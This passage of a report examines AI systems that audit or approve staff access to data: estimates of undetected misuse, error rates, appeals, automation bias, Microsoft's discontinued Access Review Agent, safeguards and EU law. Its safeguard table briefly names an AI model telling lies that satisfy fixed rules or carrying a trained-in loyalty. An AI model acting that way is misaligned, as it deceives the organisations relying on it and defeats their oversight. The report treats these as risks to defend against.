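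The formula assumes that the routes are independent, meaning that offenders found by one route are as likely as other offenders to be found by the second. This is often false. An officer who searches for a former girlfriend hundreds of times is likely both to trigger the software and to make her suspicious. Such cases increase the overlap, which makes the estimate too low. If ten officers had been on both lists, N would have been only 60, however many discreet offenders there were. The opposite error occurs when each route finds a different kind of misuse. If the software looked for repeated searches and the complaints were about single ones, few officers would be on both lists and the estimate would be too high.

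Two routes can also look more separate than they are. The Institute for Justice lists a deputy in Pinellas County, Florida, who allegedly searched Flock 300 times for a woman he wanted to date. He was arrested after TCPalm reporters noticed unusual patterns in the department's audit data. The reporters were a valuable check on the department, but people looking for patterns in a log tend to find the same offenders as software doing the same thing. Complaints from victims and tips from colleagues make a better second route for this calculation, as long as an alert didn't prompt them.

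### Errors by group, delays, appeals and drift

An average error rate can hide a group that the system treats badly. Suppose an auditor wrongly flags 100 of 10,000 innocent staff, or 1%. If 55 of the 100 come from the 1,000 people who regularly cover for absent colleagues, their rate is 5.5%, while everyone else's is 0.5%. Organisations should therefore calculate error rates by job and shift as well as by characteristics such as sex, ethnicity and disability. Calculating rates by these characteristics requires holding sensitive data about staff, which people who investigate flags should not be able to see. For a very small group, such as a dozen nurses who insert intravenous lines, a monthly rate means little, and reading every case is more useful.

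For lockouts, the organisation needs to know how long innocent people wait to get their access back. If 18 of 20 lockouts end within an hour and two last four days, the median is under an hour and doesn't reflect the two long waits. The longest waits can matter most. WSB Radio reports that Atlanta's police chief said plate-reader searches were connected to 62.2% of the city's homicides in 2026, so a detective who is wrongly locked out could lose time on a murder investigation.

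An organisation can uphold most appeals and still leave most wrongful flags uncorrected. If an AI auditor wrongly flags 100 people, ten appeal and eight win, the organisation could report that it upheld 80% of appeals, though it corrected only 8% of the mistakes. Few appeals may mean that flags are accurate, or that staff don't know about the procedure or fear that using it will make them look guilty. Investigating a random sample of flagged people who didn't appeal would help distinguish these explanations.

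All of these figures change as people learn how the system judges them. In the housing office imagined earlier, staff discovered that "arrears review" always got a request approved. If the phrase appeared in 20% of requests in January and 70% in June with no change in the work, the stated reasons have lost much of their value. Meta's daily test on past requests can catch a change in the model, but those requests do not include employees' newest workarounds. Testers need both a fixed set of cases for comparison over time and new cases that use those workarounds.

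### Microsoft's Access Review Agent

Many organisations rely on a human approver to catch the AI's mistakes. Microsoft's Access Review Agent, which advised managers on whether employees should keep their access, divided the work among a scoring rule, a language model and a human reviewer.

According to Microsoft, the scoring rule was based on whether the person had signed in, had left the organisation or had recently changed jobs, and whether they had much in common with others who had the same access. The rule produced the recommendation. A language model wrote the justification and answered the reviewer's questions in a Teams chat before the reviewer decided.

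*The Microsoft Entra agent for smarter access governance* (Bawa, 2025) said that the agent applied "human-like reasoning", but a fixed score determined the recommendation. The fixed score was probably a strength, because an employee can't change it by persuasion. The weakness was that the language model had to justify a recommendation it hadn't made, and a fluent paragraph can make a few account facts look like a considered judgement. For instance, a recent sign-in shows that an employee can still use the payroll files, but not that she needs them.

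The score also depended partly on decisions from previous reviews. If a manager approved someone's access last quarter without checking it, that approval could count in the person's favour this quarter. Microsoft's manual doesn't give the weights, so it is unclear how much past decisions affected the score.

An article on Practical 365, a website for administrators of Microsoft systems, criticised the agent for using no more information than manual reviews do. The agent could have checked whether members of a group had edited the group's files or posted messages, which would be better evidence of need than a sign-in. The article put the price of computing capacity at $4 a unit. A review with 20 decisions used 4.5 units on average, so the agent's advice cost about 90 cents per decision. The agent handled only reviews with up to 35 decisions, which excluded the longest lists, where reviewers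 are presumably most tempted to approve everything.

Microsoft removed the preview on 27 March 2026 and did not bring the agent to general release, citing customer feedback during the preview. It said it hoped to build that feedback and what it had learned into its ordinary access reviews. This doesn't show whether reviewers trusted the agent too much, too little or about the right amount.

### How often reviewers catch wrong recommendations

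The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's incorrect advice or to overlook problems the machine fails to flag. A manager who receives a gatekeeper's recommendations risks the first error, and a supervisor who sees only an auditor's flags risks the second.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from an AI. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did much better when the suggestion was wrong, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

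A warning label may not help much. In an earlier experiment, Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians advice that people had written, but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the clinicians less accurate regardless of its label.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports milder results. Members of the public followed incorrect advice from an AI decision aid in 9% of trials, and cadets at the US military academy at West Point did so in 3.9%. These appear to be percentages of all trials, including those with correct advice, so people probably followed a larger share of the wrong advice. The experiment didn't test whether people notice what an AI leaves out.

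The type of participant may explain part of the difference between studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine had recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Where experts did work that matched their real jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. This suggests that a data owner judging requests for tables they know well may be less prone to the bias than a manager confirming 200 permissions in systems they have never used. However, experts can still be misled at a familiar task, as the radiologists were.

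Testing reviewers only in the month after launch could mislead about how they will behave a year later. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their earlier habits.

None of these experiments involved approving access to data, so an organisation has to test its own reviewers. It can mix recommendations it knows are wrong into their normal work and count how many they reject. It should also count how many correct recommendations they overrule. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. If reviewers correct 30% of the wrong ones, 35 remain. If they also overrule 2% of the 950 correct ones, they add 19 errors. The total is then 54, so human sign-off has made the decisions slightly worse while appearing to make them safer.

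Reviewers could do better if they decided some cases before seeing the AI's recommendation, since they would have to look at the evidence. This takes longer, so it may be practical only for the most sensitive data and a random share of the rest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also suggests helping people to form accurate expectations of a system. For example, if reviewers read that the last audit found six wrong approvals in 100, all for staff who had changed teams, they would know to check requests from such staff more closely.

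### Supervising the system

No safeguard covers every kind of failure, and each has a price.

| Safeguard | Main cost | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Limited powers | Real misuse continues until a person acts | Reviewers who accept the AI's advice without checking |
| Fixed rules outside the model | Refusals of legitimate work that nobody foresaw | Lies that satisfy the rules |
| Separate control of settings and logs | Extra staff and slower changes | Insiders who cooperate, or a loyalty trained into the model |
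| Outside evaluation | Fees, and another party that sees sensitive records | Misuse that the evaluators did not think to test |
| Reasons and appeal | Staff time, and a warning to real offenders | Wrongful approvals, because no requester appeals against one |
| A second auditor | More investigations and more intrusion | Blind spots that both auditors share |

An AI auditor needs permission to read logs and add cases to a queue, but not to change anyone's access or send email. It should be able to open private messages only when a particular case requires it. Microsoft's agent had much the same limits, with permission to read information for the review and save its recommendations. When waiting for a person would be dangerous, the system can limit how fast an employee retrieves records instead of locking them out. If a thief is copying 1,000 records an hour and a reviewer takes four hours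 to respond, a cap of 20 an hour reduces the loss from 4,000 records to 80. An innocent employee could still do some work under the cap.

The fixed rules should cover conditions that no explanation can excuse. For example, nobody may approve their own request or keep an account after leaving the job. These rules must rely on records that the requester can't edit, such as the staff directory. An emergency override reduces the harm from refusals, but hospitals found that staff can use it so often that nobody can check every use.

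Separation of duties has to cover the AI auditor's instructions as well as the data. Whoever writes the instructions should be unable to delete log entries or close alerts, and a second person should approve each change to them. Otherwise a manager could tell the auditor to ignore one account, then delete that instruction before anyone saw it. The model that approved a request should not audit the approval, and alerts about administrators should go to someone outside their chain of command. A police force with eight officers can't divide the work this way. Small forces could share an auditor controlled by a state agency, though the agency would then hold search records from all of them.

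The log should also record what human reviewers contributed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a standard for human control that requires a system's behaviour to be traceable to someone who understood it and could influence it. The log should therefore include the evidence on the reviewer's screen, the AI's recommendation, whether the reviewer changed it, and how long they took, because a reviewer's name next to a decision isn't enough to meet that standard.

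Outside evaluators should choose the random samples and planted cases themselves, and their contract should let them publish unfavourable results. Elected bodies can set the requirements. Atlanta's mayor said he would ask the city council for a public hearing and work with it to write oversight standards for the plate readers into law, according to Abusaid. A council can demand error rates, but it needs someone with access to the case files to check the police department's figures.

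A person accused by an auditor needs enough detail to respond. If the notice lists the licence plate searched, the time and the case number, an officer can point out that they swapped two digits, which they couldn't do if it only said "unusual activity". The person who decides the appeal should not have made the first decision, and should read the evidence before the AI's verdict. In a serious case, immediate notice could give an offender time to destroy evidence. The organisation could delay the notice with the approval of someone outside the investigation, and set a deadline for telling the person.

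The value of a second auditor depends on how its errors overlap with those of the first. Suppose each of two auditors misses 30% of misuse and wrongly flags 2% of innocent staff. If their errors are independent, the organisation can choose between these results:

| Whom the organisation investigates | Misuse missed | Innocent staff flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone whom either auditor flags | 9% | about 4% |
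| Only people whom both flag | 51% | 0.04% |

Combining methods that look at different evidence would catch much more misuse than running two copies of the same model, which would tend to miss the same cases. For example, a detector that looks for repeated license-plate searches and a person who compares randomly chosen searches with case files miss different kinds of misuse, and complaints from victims could expose cases that both miss.

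If both auditors are language models, the second should reach its verdict before seeing the first one's. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* reports a pilot experiment in which AI agents responded differently to false findings depending on the source the researchers named, although the comparison had some weaknesses.

### European law in December 2026

European Union law already restricts some of these systems, and stricter rules will apply from December 2027. EU law does not govern how Georgia's police audit their officers, and London's police are subject to British law.

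Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Automatic dismissal would clearly fall under the article. A one-hour lockout probably would not, but one that stopped somebody from working for weeks might.

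Token human approval may not exempt a system from Article 22 of the GDPR. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a third party relies heavily on it. An employer that suspends nearly everyone its AI auditor scores as dangerous may therefore have trouble arguing that its managers make the decisions.

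The EU's AI Act classifies systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour as "high-risk", which seems to cover an AI auditor of employees' data access. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, notes that tools that profile people, including by scoring their reliability or behaviour, cannot use an exemption for lower-risk systems. An anomaly detector that ranks staff by how suspicious they look would therefore remain high-risk.

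A gatekeeper is harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) exclude everyday management decisions that don't materially change a worker's rights or obligations. Refusing an analyst access to one table would probably count as an everyday decision, but refusals that stopped the analyst from doing the job or fed into an appraisal might not. Under the draft, an AI system can also be "making" a decision when a person formally takes it but relies significantly on the system's output. As in the SCHUFA case, having a person sign off wouldn't necessarily change the legal position.

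The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an employer that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must keep the system's logs for at least six months, monitor how the system works, and suspend it if it may present a serious risk. Before using the system at work, the employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. It must also tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them. A force that ran a programme like London's in an EU country would have to tell its officers about the system beforehand, but not necessarily when it planned to act on the results.

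These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one of those standards had appeared by October 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for workplace systems.

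The Act's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring feelings or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. An AI auditor that listened to calls for signs of resentment could therefore break the law. One that looked for resentment in the wording of typed messages, as the models in the simulated company did, would probably fall outside the ban but could still be a high-risk system.
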